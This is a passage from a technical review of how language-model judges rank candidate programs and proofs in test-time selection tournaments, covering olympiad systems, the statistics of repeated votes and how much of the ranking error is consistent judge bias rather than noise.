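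Parts of the pipeline other than the judge also limit the score. No ranking of this pool could earn more than 499.51 points, however many rounds went into it. Some clusters also mix good programs with bad ones. To measure this, the team labelled each program good if it reached the best score found for its subtask and bad otherwise, then checked how well each cluster's majority label predicted its members' labels. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is best) was between about 0.89 and 0.95 and improved with more test inputs. Mixing happens because two programs can agree on 100 random inputs and still differ on a rare case or in speed, and it matters because the judge reads only one of them.

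The effect of the choice of representative is the clearest sign that the judge is not the only limit. When representatives were picked at random, the score fell by 40 points, although the clusters were the same and the programs submitted from each were still those with the longest reasoning. Only the code that the judge read was different. If that drop is not mostly luck, the level at which the curve flattens depends heavily on which programs enter the tournament, and a better way to pick representatives might raise that level further without any change to the judge.

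The explanation that Samadi and colleagues prefer is therefore still possible. The score was 53 points below the unlimited score, and for four subtasks the best program was not in the top 50 clusters after ten rounds. A judge that consistently underrates certain correct programs would produce both results. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports that at IOI 2025, having a model pick the best of several programs did far worse than picking by the true score. The study links the shortfall to the difficulty of the problems and the lack of access to the official tests, and it doesn't settle whether more judging would have helped.

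Tracking the position of the best cluster in the GenCluster data after one, ten and thirty rounds would show whether the ranking itself stops improving. Samadi and colleagues used a single judge, so their curve can't be used to separate the judge's weaknesses from the effects of the rest of the pipeline. Repeating the tournament with a different judge and everything else unchanged would help. If the score levelled off at the same value with both judges, the clusters, the representatives or the submission limit would be the likelier cause.

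### Later olympiad systems did without the tournament

Open-weight models soon did better at the same contest. In June 2026, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported 570.0 points on the 2025 problems for NVIDIA's own model and up to 585.0 for other open models. None of the later systems with a published selection method uses a tournament between programs.

The simplest replacement is a filter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sampling 500 candidates per problem and discarding those that fail the sample tests, exceed the length limit or include a statement that the model could not solve the problem. The system then submits the 50 with the longest reasoning from those that remain. Samadi and colleagues found that choosing by length did worse than choosing at random, but they used a different model and did not apply these filters.

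Other systems used the official grader's results on earlier submissions to write better programs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters wrote 20 programs per round for up to 50 rounds and scored 343.37, enough for a silver medal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 40 programs per round and scored 439.28, just enough for gold. With a larger budget, it scored 507.66.

Ficek and colleagues took the same approach, although all five had worked on GenCluster. Their new method, GenCorrect, runs five rounds for each problem. Each round produces up to 200 programs and picks ten for submission, mainly by how much their code differs. Similar programs are then separated by a fixed rule based on features such as length and whether the program compiles. No model judges the candidates. The next round's prompt includes some of the submitted programs and their scores on each subtask.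 On the 2025 problems, the larger of their two models went from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. These rounds keep adding information because each produces new programs and new grader results, whereas another tournament round only adds more judgments of the same programs.

During IOI 2026, the team ran a version of this system live, under the contestants' time and submission limits but outside the official ranking. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human contestant at 498.27. For the last round, they enlarged the pool to 1,000 programs and brought back only the code-execution part of GenCluster. The model wrote test generators, validators and a scoring script, the system ran all the candidates, and the script chose the final ten. It is unclear how much this added, since the standard procedure averaged 521.72 in later runs and the live score was within their range. *InfiX-V1*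 (2026) describes a similar loop for IOI 2026, with 200 programs per round and up to ten submissions chosen by compilation, sample tests and diversity.

These results don't show that the tournament was a poor selector, because the newer systems use different models and the IOI rules allow 50 graded attempts at each problem. That much reliable feedback, which most users don't have, reduces the need for a model's opinion.

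Mathematical proofs offer no such feedback, and models still judged them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes another NVIDIA system, which scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold cutoff. The system reduces the candidate proofs for each problem to at most three finalists. Three versions of one model then each mark every finalist 16 times, and the proof with the highest average across its 48 marks wins, without any pairwise comparison of the finalists.

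Even that much judging left errors. The system's own judges put its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave, and a separate jury of models from other companies reached roughly the same figure. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot the models share rather than to noise. In their development tests, one wrong proof received full marks in all 24 judgments from the three versions, although a counterexample refutes its answer. This is much more direct evidence of a limit in model judges than the flat part of the GenCluster curve, because the repeated verdicts are on record and all accept a wrong answer.

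## Random error in judgments and how fast repetition removes it

In the olympiad tournament, ten comparisons per cluster left each win rate uncertain by up to 16 percentage points. Some of that uncertainty comes from the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same two programs. The rest comes from the choice of opponents, since each cluster was compared with only about ten of several hundred. Extra comparisons reduce both, but with diminishing returns, and two candidates of similar quality can stay in the wrong order for far longer than ten rounds.

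### Why verdicts change from call to call

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it computes. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the model follows its probabilities exactly, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. A judge that reasons before scoring may make thousands of these choices, and an early choice can determine whether its reasoning reaches the edge case on which the program it is judging fails.

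Even at temperature 0, a model on a company's servers may give different replies to the same prompt. The servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds, and this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

Position bias behaves like noise and averages out if the system randomizes the candidate order for each call. With a fixed order, it shifts every call in the same direction.

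The random draw of opponents adds noise even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. A candidate that always beats 80% of the pool and always loses to the rest may, in ten games, meet four of the opponents that beat it, or none. One game against a random opponent has variance p(1 − p), where p is the candidate's average win rate, regardless of how much of the noise comes from the judge and how much from the draw. Suppose a candidate beats half the pool 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.8, so the variance is 0.16. The judge's inconsistency accounts for 0.1375 of that and the draw for 0.0225. Repeating the same pairs reduces only the judge's part, while adding new opponents reduces both.

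### How often the same judge contradicts itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judge read two chatbots' conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark and named the better chatbot or declared a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. If it departs from its usual verdict with probability f on every pair, and ties are rare, three runs agree with probability (1 − f)³ + f³, so 61.3% agreement corresponds to an f of about 15%.

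Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Qwen3-32B's alpha with itself was 0.563, not much higher than the 0.478 between different people who rated the same conversations. Llama 3.1, an older model with 70 billion parameters, had an alpha of 0.265 with itself.

For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 questions, with the responses in random order each time. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that question. For half the questions, no more than about 5% of the verdicts differed, but for 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. The share reached 56% on one reasoning question, and it could exceed half because the models could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for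 the other.

These rates depend on the candidates as well as the judge. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them in isolation, and judges would probably change their verdicts less often on pairs with a clear winner. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to draw the same distinction. A changed verdict is much stronger evidence of judge error when the candidates differ greatly in strength than when they are nearly equal, where changes are expected noise that averages out over many comparisons.

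Yagubyan also measured how many votes a judge needs to give a stable verdict. One vote matched the majority of all 50 votes 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure how repeatable the verdict is, and a judge could reach 100% while preferring the worse response, because its votes are compared only with its own majority.

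### The square-root law for win rates

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. One game has variance p(1 − p), and the average of G independent games has variance p(1 − p)/G. The standard error of the win rate is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/G).

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of G, the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. For a candidate with a true win rate of 0.8, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points after 10 games, 6.3 after 40 and 4.0 after 100.

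A ranking depends on the difference between two win rates, which is noisier than either rate alone. Take two candidates with true win rates of 0.8 and 0.7, each measured over G comparisons. The observed difference has a mean of 0.1 and, because the variances add, a standard error of √((0.16 + 0.21)/G). By the normal approximation, the better candidate finishes ahead with probability Φ(0.1/√(0.37/G)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

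| Games per candidate | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 70% |
| 40 | 9.6 points | 85% |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 95% |
| 200 | 4.3 points | 99% |

The approximation is good even for ten games. In an exact calculation, the better candidate finishes ahead 60% of the time, level 18% and behind 22%, so breaking ties with a coin toss puts it ahead 69% of the time.

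Real pools have more than one close rival. If the candidate with a true win rate of 0.8 has ten rivals at 0.7, it finishes first only about 23% of the time after ten games each, because at least one rival is likely to have been lucky. After 100 games each, it finishes first about 73% of the time.

The number of games needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap between two candidates' win rates. Separating 0.80 from 0.75 with 95% confidence takes about 380 games per candidate. In a pool of 128, each candidate has only 127 possible opponents, so most of those games would be rematches.

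Ten rounds therefore leave a lot of noise in the order of close rivals. *SABER-Math* (2026), which ranks search results by their relevance to mathematical queries, uses 20 rounds of Swiss pairing and reports that this is enough for its purposes. When the goal is to pick a single answer, the order of close rivals matters only if they differ in correctness. Swapping two correct programs doesn't change selection accuracy, so accuracy can stop rising while the ranking is still getting more precise.

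### Repeated votes in a knockout

A knockout is more exposed to noise because a single loss eliminates a candidate. In a bracket of 128, a candidate that wins each comparison with probability 0.8 survives all seven matches only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The system can reduce this risk by asking the judge about each match several times and advancing the candidate with more votes. If the votes are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of winning a match by majority.

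| Votes per match | Chance of winning a match | Chance of winning all seven | Judge calls for the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 21% | 127 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 46% | 381 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 66% | 635 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 92% | 1,397 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 99% | 2,667 |

Taking eleven votes per match still requires only about a sixth of the 8,128 calls in a full round robin. Stopping each match once a candidate has six votes gives the same winner with fewer calls. If each vote goes to the better candidate with probability 0.8, a match takes about 7.5 calls on average instead of 11.

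*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the probability that a knockout of this kind returns a wrong answer approaches zero as the number of model calls grows. The probability falls exponentially or by a power law, depending on how the system uses the extra calls. The proof assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct answer, and that it does better than a random guess when it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one.

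A short argument shows why. Let g be the chance that one attempt is correct, and let q be the chance that one vote prefers a correct candidate to an incorrect one. All N attempts are wrong with probability (1 − g)^N. Otherwise, follow a correct candidate through the bracket, and if it loses to another correct candidate, follow that one instead. The tournament now fails only if the candidate we are following loses to an incorrect one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, a majority of m independent votes makes this mistake with probability at most e^(−2m(q − ½)²), provided that q is above one half. With log₂ N rounds, the total chance of failure is at most

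(1 − g)^N + log₂ N × e^(−2m(q − ½)²).

More candidates shrink the first term and more votes per match shrink the second, but the number of votes needed can be very large. If q is 0.55, the correct candidate needs about 600 votes per match to win all seven matches 95% of the time, or roughly 75,000 calls for the whole bracket.

The argument also depends on q being above one half against every incorrect candidate that the correct one meets. An average above one half is not enough, because a single opponent that the judge consistently prefers can eliminate the correct candidate. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a league, which ranks each candidate by its average win rate against several opponents. The league's assumptions are less easily violated, since a correct candidate can lose to one rival every time and still have the best average.

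Both calculations treat repeated votes as independent evidence. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) cites older theory on comparisons whose errors persist when the query is repeated. In that setting, a second vote on the same pair adds no information, and only comparisons with other candidates can help.

### What repeated evaluation adds in practice

Experiments show much smaller gains from repetition than the formula for independent votes suggests. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench V2. The successful attempt scored higher in 74.7% of the pairs with a single evaluation, and in 77.5% with an average of 16. If the judge had an independent 74.7% chance of being right each time it evaluated any pair, a majority of 15 votes would be right about 98% of the time. Evidently the judge is right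 nearly every time on many pairs, which leaves little room for improvement, and usually wrong on others, where averaging cannot help.

The gain was larger when the judge compared pairs of robot videos to determine which robot had made more progress. Accuracy rose from 81.5% with one evaluation to 87.4% with eight, then levelled off.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested repetition by having models judge, yes or no, whether a summary is consistent with the article it summarizes. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Turning off random sampling gave slightly lower accuracy than an average single run. The differences are at most 0.7 points and no larger than the usual variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's interpretation that removing the randomness lowers accuracy. It is safer to conclude that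 turning off sampling makes a verdict repeatable but not more accurate, because it fixes one reading of the candidates instead of averaging several.

### A finer score scale

Some of the noise arises in the last step, when the judge turns its assessment into a whole number. Suppose a judge is scoring two programs from 1 to 5. It gives program A a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and program B a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely score for both is 5, which is a tie, but the expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6, so A wins. This is why Kwok and colleagues use expected scores in their tournament. They never saw two expected scores tie, whereas whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons with one evaluation and in 5.5% after averaging 16 evaluations.

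Kwok and colleagues also raised accuracy on the Terminal-Bench pairs from 73.1% to 77.5% by using expected scores, which average 20 score levels weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single level. One evaluation with expected scores was about as accurate as the average of 16 evaluations with whole-number scores.

In one of their examples, the task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Both attempts produced a faster query, but only one properly checked that the output was the same, and the other failed. In 100 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 5, the whole-number scores favored the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never favored the wrong one. Expected scores on the same scale favored the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have picked the correct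 attempt about 56 times in 100, so the probabilities contained information that rounding discarded.

Some companies do not let users see these probabilities. Kwok and colleagues therefore passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. They compared these expected scores with the average of GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

| Evaluations averaged | Whole-number scores, correct | Whole-number scores, tied | Expected scores, correct |
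|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 78.4% | 5.8% | 80.9% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.2% |

The test counts a tie as a failure, which makes repetition look more useful than it is. If a coin toss decided each tie, the whole-number scores would be right on about 80.4% of the pairs after one evaluation and 81.6% after 16. The gain from repetition would shrink from 4.2 points to about 1.2, close to the 1.1 points that the expected scores gain. Expected scores would also lose their advantage. So for GPT-5.5, unlike in the database example, most of the benefit of repetition and of expected scores comes from breaking ties, and averaging removes little further error.

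### V1's gains and where they stop

Singh and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of comparisons in their Swiss tournament, V1-Infer. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 programs for each problem in version 6 of LiveCodeBench and then judged them. On hard problems, a single program was correct 40.2% of the time, while the program chosen by the tournament with a budget of 3N, or 48 comparisons, was correct 63.9% of the time. The gain on medium problems was 15.4 points. Easy problems left almost no room for improvement because 99.3% of single attempts were already correct.

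The jump from 40.2% to 63.9% compares 48 judge calls with no judging at all, so it includes both the benefit of having a judge and the benefit of asking it repeatedly. Singh and colleagues also tried budgets of N and 2N, and for most models and benchmarks accuracy rose or held steady as the budget grew. But their curves could not show where the improvement ends, because their largest budget was 3N, which puts each program in only six comparisons on average.

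Buvanesh and colleagues ran the same tournament for longer, with the same model and version of LiveCodeBench. Accuracy levelled off at every pool size from 8 to 128 candidates. Kwok and colleagues also found flat results between 3N and 7N on Terminal-Bench V2. The gains that Singh and colleagues report come from the early part of the tournament, before accuracy levels off.

Singh and colleagues found that pairing candidates with similar scores gave 76.3% accuracy at 3N, against 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five of the 131 problems. In Buvanesh and colleagues' comparison, random pairing stabilized the ranking faster than V1-Infer, probably because verdicts on similar candidates are less consistent. The two findings are compatible, since a less stable ranking can still put a correct program first more often. On LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer had less consistent error than the random groups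 of four in SCORPIO.

Buvanesh and colleagues also measured how fast the noise in a ranking falls as rounds are added. They ran SCORPIO 20 times on the same pool and computed p(1 − p) for each pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate, where p is the probability that the incorrect one ranks higher. The average over all pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of rounds. Going from 10 rounds to 20 reduced it by 19% to 28%, so the rankings were still becoming more stable after ten rounds.

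This variance falls as 1/√M, more slowly than the variance of each candidate's average score, which falls as 1/M. A likely reason is that a pair's order is uncertain only if the gap between the two true averages is comparable to the standard error. The standard error shrinks as 1/√M, and so does the range of gaps that leave the order uncertain. If the gaps are spread fairly evenly near zero, the share of uncertain pairs shrinks at the same rate. Halving the noise in the ranking then takes four times as many rounds, as does halving the error of a win rate.

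In these measurements, averaging also reduces the squared bias, p², at first. For the two candidates with win rates of 0.8 and 0.7, p is about 0.30 after 10 games, 0.15 after 40 and 0.05 after 100. The squared bias therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.02 and then to 0.0025, although the judge's preferences have not changed. This early fall happens only for pairs in which the correct candidate already has the higher average score, so it does not show that the judge has corrected a mistaken preference.

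## Consistent error and the ranking that repetition settles on

With enough votes on one pair, the majority settles on the verdict the judge gives more often, right or wrong. More votes therefore improve accuracy only if the judge gets enough pairs right more than half of the time.

### Majority votes from a judge that is sometimes wrong

Suppose that a pool contains many pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. A single call favors the correct candidate with probability 0.9 on 60% of the pairs, 0.6 on another 25%, and 0.3 on the remaining 15%. One vote per pair is then right

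0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 73.5%

of the time. The binomial distribution gives the accuracy of larger majorities, if repeated votes on the same pair are independent draws with that pair's probability.

| Votes per pair | Pairs at 0.9 | Pairs at 0.6 | Pairs at 0.3 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% | 22% | 77.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 75% | 8% | 80.0% |
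| 51 | 100% | 93% | under 1% | 83.2% |
| 101 | 100% | 98% | under 1% | 84.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |

Going from one vote to 11 adds 6.0 points on the easy pairs and 3.8 on the middle ones, but subtracts 3.3 on the pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. By then the easy pairs can't improve any further. Another ten votes add only about one point, so the curve looks flat at around 80%, although the limit for this judge is 85%, the share of pairs on which it is right more often than wrong.

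More votes can also lower accuracy. If the judge is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the pairs and 0.4 on the other 40%, accuracy rises from 70.0% with one vote to 72.4% with three, then falls to 69.8% with 11 and approaches 60% as more are added. Accuracy rises at first because the easy pairs improve faster than the hard ones get worse. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports similar rises and falls in systems that vote over a model's answers, where extra calls improved results on easy questions and worsened them on difficult ones.

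### What happens when real judges vote

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured the same effect on yes-or-no judgments. A judge reads a research report or the record of a coding agent's work and decides whether it meets one specific requirement, and its decision is compared with an answer already set by human annotators. Six models voted up to nine times on each requirement in a sample. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. On the coding records, five of the six models ended 0.6 to 4.0 points above their single-vote scores.

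The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes but fell to 3.6 points below its starting score with nine. Peng and colleagues grouped the requirements by how often the model judged them correctly in the nine runs. It was right more than half of the time on 80.2% of them, and a majority of seven votes raised accuracy on these to 99.6%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine.

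The zero follows from the method, since the same nine runs defined the groups. The overall decline also looks larger than it is. Losing the last correct verdicts on 19.8% of the requirements can lower plain accuracy by at most 2.1 points. But the reported score gives equal weight to each category of requirement and to yes and no answers, so a few verdicts in a small category can change it a lot.

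The correlation between the errors of repeated votes also describes this problem. It is 0 if the votes err independently and 1 if all votes on a pair are right or wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on 419 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark for judges. It was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen 3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes of the same quality would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because each vote was more likely to be wrong than right.

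Yang and colleagues predict the accuracy of larger juries by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair. They draw this chance from a beta distribution with parameters a·s and (1 − a)·s, where a is the accuracy of one vote, ρ is the error correlation and s = 1/ρ − 1. When the correlation is high, the chance is close to 0 or 1 for most pairs. This model missed the observed accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 when votes were assumed to be independent. The comparison slightly favors the beta model, because its correlation comes from the same votes it then predicts.

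The beta distribution also gives the limit on accuracy with unlimited votes, which is the share of pairs where the judge is more likely than not to pick correctly. For a judge with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, that share is about 81%, so all the extra votes together would add about one percentage point.

A judge that is merely too lenient could still be useful if the system required near-unanimous approval rather than a majority. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this idea on solutions to mathematics problems. For each number of votes, the study used the rejection threshold that caught the most incorrect solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones. With one of its two judge models, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of incorrect solutions caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on one problem set and left it at 35.6% on the other. This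 is probably because the judge approves many incorrect solutions as often as correct ones, so no threshold can separate them.

### More votes on a pair, or more opponents

Extra judge calls can go to pairs that have already met or to new pairings. When the same pair is repeated, the result converges on the judge's majority verdict for that pair. As a candidate meets more opponents, its score converges on its average win rate, which can rank two candidates in the opposite order from the majority verdict between them.

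Take a correct program that beats the rest of the pool 80% of the time and an incorrect one that beats it 65% of the time. When the two meet, the judge prefers the incorrect program in 90% of calls. Repeated votes on this pair make the wrong verdict all but certain. In a round robin with n other candidates, the expected win rates are

(0.8n + 0.1)/(n + 1) and (0.65n + 0.9)/(n + 1),

so the correct program leads as soon as 0.15n exceeds 0.8, which takes six other candidates. In a pool of 128 it leads by 79% to 65%, and the error on the one pair hardly matters.

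Comparing a program with new opponents does not help if the judge makes the same error every time, such as overlooking a bug whenever it reads the code. The extra comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the program's undeserved win rate. A judge's preference for a certain style of answer could have the same effect.

Ranking by average win rate can also put an incorrect program first even when the judge usually prefers the correct program in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose the correct program wins 60% of its comparisons against every opponent, while one incorrect program beats all the weak candidates 95% of the time. The incorrect program will have a win rate near 95% and finish first, although it usually loses to the correct one. A knockout with enough votes per match would choose the correct program.

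Chen and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind their knockout and league guarantees do not imply each other. The league requires some correct candidates to have an average win rate at least Δ above that of every incorrect candidate, so a single incorrect candidate with an unusually high win rate breaks the condition. When the condition holds and the pool contains such correct candidates, the league's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of opponents per candidate.

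The bound is very conservative. For 128 candidates, a Δ of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, it requires about 7,700 comparisons per candidate. In the experiment with 16 candidates, accuracy stopped rising once each candidate had faced four or five opponents, at about the level reached by a full round robin. A win rate based on so few opponents is noisy, so either the candidates were not close on most problems or more opponents could not correct the remaining errors.

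Another of their experiments supports the second explanation, at least for knockouts. Chen and colleagues used a mixture of two older models to write and compare answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the questions where the pool had contained both correct and incorrect answers and the judge had favored the correct ones in more than half of the comparisons. Later rounds counted more toward that share. In fresh runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as the pool grew, and then levelled off. With a stricter cutoff for the judge, the plateau moved closer to 100%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from questions that passed the filter by luck, since they could only estimate how often the judge is right.

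### Sorting when errors are permanent

Further calls can fail to improve a ranking even when the judge's errors favor no particular candidate. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study n items with a true order and a single comparison result for each pair. The result favors the better item with probability at least ½ + γ, for some constant γ > 0, and repeating the comparison returns the same result. Errors on different pairs are independent, so an item that wrongly wins one comparison is no more likely to win the next.

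Under these conditions, no method can be expected to recover the exact order of a long list. When two items are adjacent in the true order, every other item is better than both or worse than both, so only their direct comparison separates them, and that single result may be wrong.

A natural substitute is the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, this order puts each of the n items within a constant times log n places of its true position, and the displacements of all items add up to a constant times n. The average displacement therefore doesn't grow with the length of the list.

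Large displacements are rare because they need many errors at once. Moving one item m places from its true position reverses m comparisons, and the altered order can fit the results as well as the true one only if at least half of those m results were wrong. The probability of this is at most e^(−2mγ²). If 80% of comparisons are right, γ is 0.3, and the bound is 17% for a move of 10 places, 1.1% for 25 places and about 0.01% for 50. A longer list has more items that could be displaced, so the maximum displacement grows with log n.

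Better algorithms cannot remove these remaining ranking errors. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that no method can guarantee slower growth in either the largest or the total displacement as the number of items, n, increases. They contribute a faster algorithm, which takes time proportional to n log n, provided that every comparison has the same chance of error and that chance is below one quarter. They call the earlier algorithm impractical, and the known bound on its running time is n raised to a power of over 800,000 when 20% of comparisons are wrong. If errors are instead independent on every call, a system can recover the true order completely by repeating each comparison a few times.

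A full round robin of 128 candidates leaves considerable uncertainty in the ranking if the judge is permanently wrong on a random 20% of pairs. Each step down the true order lowers the expected win rate by about half a percentage point, but the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about five points, equivalent to roughly ten places. In a ranking by wins, the best candidate may easily finish several places down, and judging the same pairs again will not change its position. The order near the top may be wrong for this reason alone, though this does no harm if the top few candidates are all correct.

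Model judges do not repeat every verdict, so extra votes have some value, but their errors are not independent across pairs. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can allow dependence, as long as each comparison still favors the better item with a fixed probability above one half, whatever the other results were. A judge that always overlooks one program's bug violates that condition. Once the program has wrongly beaten nine correct ones, it will probably beat the tenth too, and its displacement can be as large as the pool.

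### Splitting the ranking error into bias and variance

Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much of the error in real rankings is consistent. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each judged their own answers to HMMT mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench programming problems and puzzle games. The pools contained 128 candidates whose correctness was known. The split of the misranking probability p into squared bias and variance comes from a short calculation. Let Z be 1 if a run misranks a given pair, ties included, and 0 otherwise, so that p is the average of Z. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and therefore

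p = E[Z²] = (E[Z])² + Var(Z) = p² + p(1 − p).

The ideal value of Z is 0, so p² is the squared distance between the average result and the ideal. The two terms, averaged over all correct–incorrect pairs, add up to the expected ranking error.

Buvanesh and colleagues estimated p from 20 runs of each procedure. If the incorrect candidate finishes ahead in 6 of 20 rankings, the estimate of p is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. Squaring the estimate gives a value that is slightly too high on average, because chance variation in the estimate raises the average of its square. The corrected squared bias is 0.09 − 0.21/19 = 0.079, and the corrected variance is 0.21 × 20/19 = 0.221. They still add up to 0.3.

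The early fall in squared bias, and the level at which it stops, both follow from the gap between the two candidates' expected scores. Let δ be the amount by which the correct candidate's expected score exceeds the incorrect one's, and σ the standard deviation of the difference in a single round. After M independent rounds, the normal approximation gives

p = Φ(−δ√M/σ).

With more rounds, p falls towards 0 if δ is positive and rises towards 1 if δ is negative. The following table assumes that the correct candidate has the higher expected score in 80% of pairs and the lower one in 20%, with a gap of 0.3σ in both cases.

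| Rounds | p, correct candidate expected to lead | p, incorrect candidate expected to lead | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The squared bias falls, then rises slightly, and ends at the share of pairs whose expected scores are in the wrong order. It stays nearly level between 10 and 20 rounds because improvement in the larger group of pairs offsets deterioration in the smaller one. The ranking can therefore still be improving while the squared bias is flat.

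Between rounds 10 and 20 of SCORPIO, squared bias changed by at most 8% across the two models and three benchmarks, while variance still fell by at least 19%. By round 20, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted the curve a + b/√M to the variance, where a is the variance that would remain after unlimited rounds. They added a to the squared bias at round 20 and estimated that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error.

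The amount of error left matters more than that final percentage, because in any procedure whose noise averages out, nearly all of the remaining error must be bias, even if very little remains. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own LiveCodeBench programs, the ranking error after 20 rounds was 0.23, of which squared bias made up 0.18. An incorrect program finished level with or above a correct one in almost a quarter of cases, and most of that error would remain after further rounds.

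The split between bias and variance also gives a rough idea of how often the judge cannot tell two candidates apart. In the long run, a pair that the judge consistently misranks adds only bias, while a pair with p = ½ adds equal amounts of bias and variance. If variance eventually makes up 1% to 9% of the error, pairs with p = ½ would account for about 2% to 18% of it. Most of the remaining error would then come from pairs on which the procedure reliably prefers the wrong answer. The exact range is very uncertain because it relies on extending a curve far beyond the 20 rounds that Buvanesh and colleagues ran.

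A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern when it made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and judged them with SCORPIO. With more judging, variance kept falling but squared bias levelled off, and selection accuracy stopped rising 9 points below pass@8. The judge read summaries of the attempts rather than the full records, which may have contributed to the bias, since a detail missing from a summary cannot affect the verdict.

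### What the split leaves out

Buvanesh and colleagues could calculate bias only because they knew which candidates were correct. Without an answer key, a system can estimate only the variance, by repeating its tournament and counting how often two candidates change places. Developers have to measure bias on a benchmark and hope the result holds for their users' questions.

At low budgets, the squared bias p² reflects noise as well as consistent error. After one round in the table above, it is 0.15 even for pairs whose expected scores are in the right order, and more rounds would remove it. Only the level that squared bias approaches after many rounds measures consistent error alone.

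Ties cause a related problem, because the definition counts equal scores as a misranking. A judge that gives every candidate 10 out of 10 in every call would have a squared bias of 1 and no variance, although it never ranks one candidate above another. Whole-number ratings often tie in the first round but seldom tie once averaged over several rounds, so part of the early fall in squared bias may come from breaking ties.

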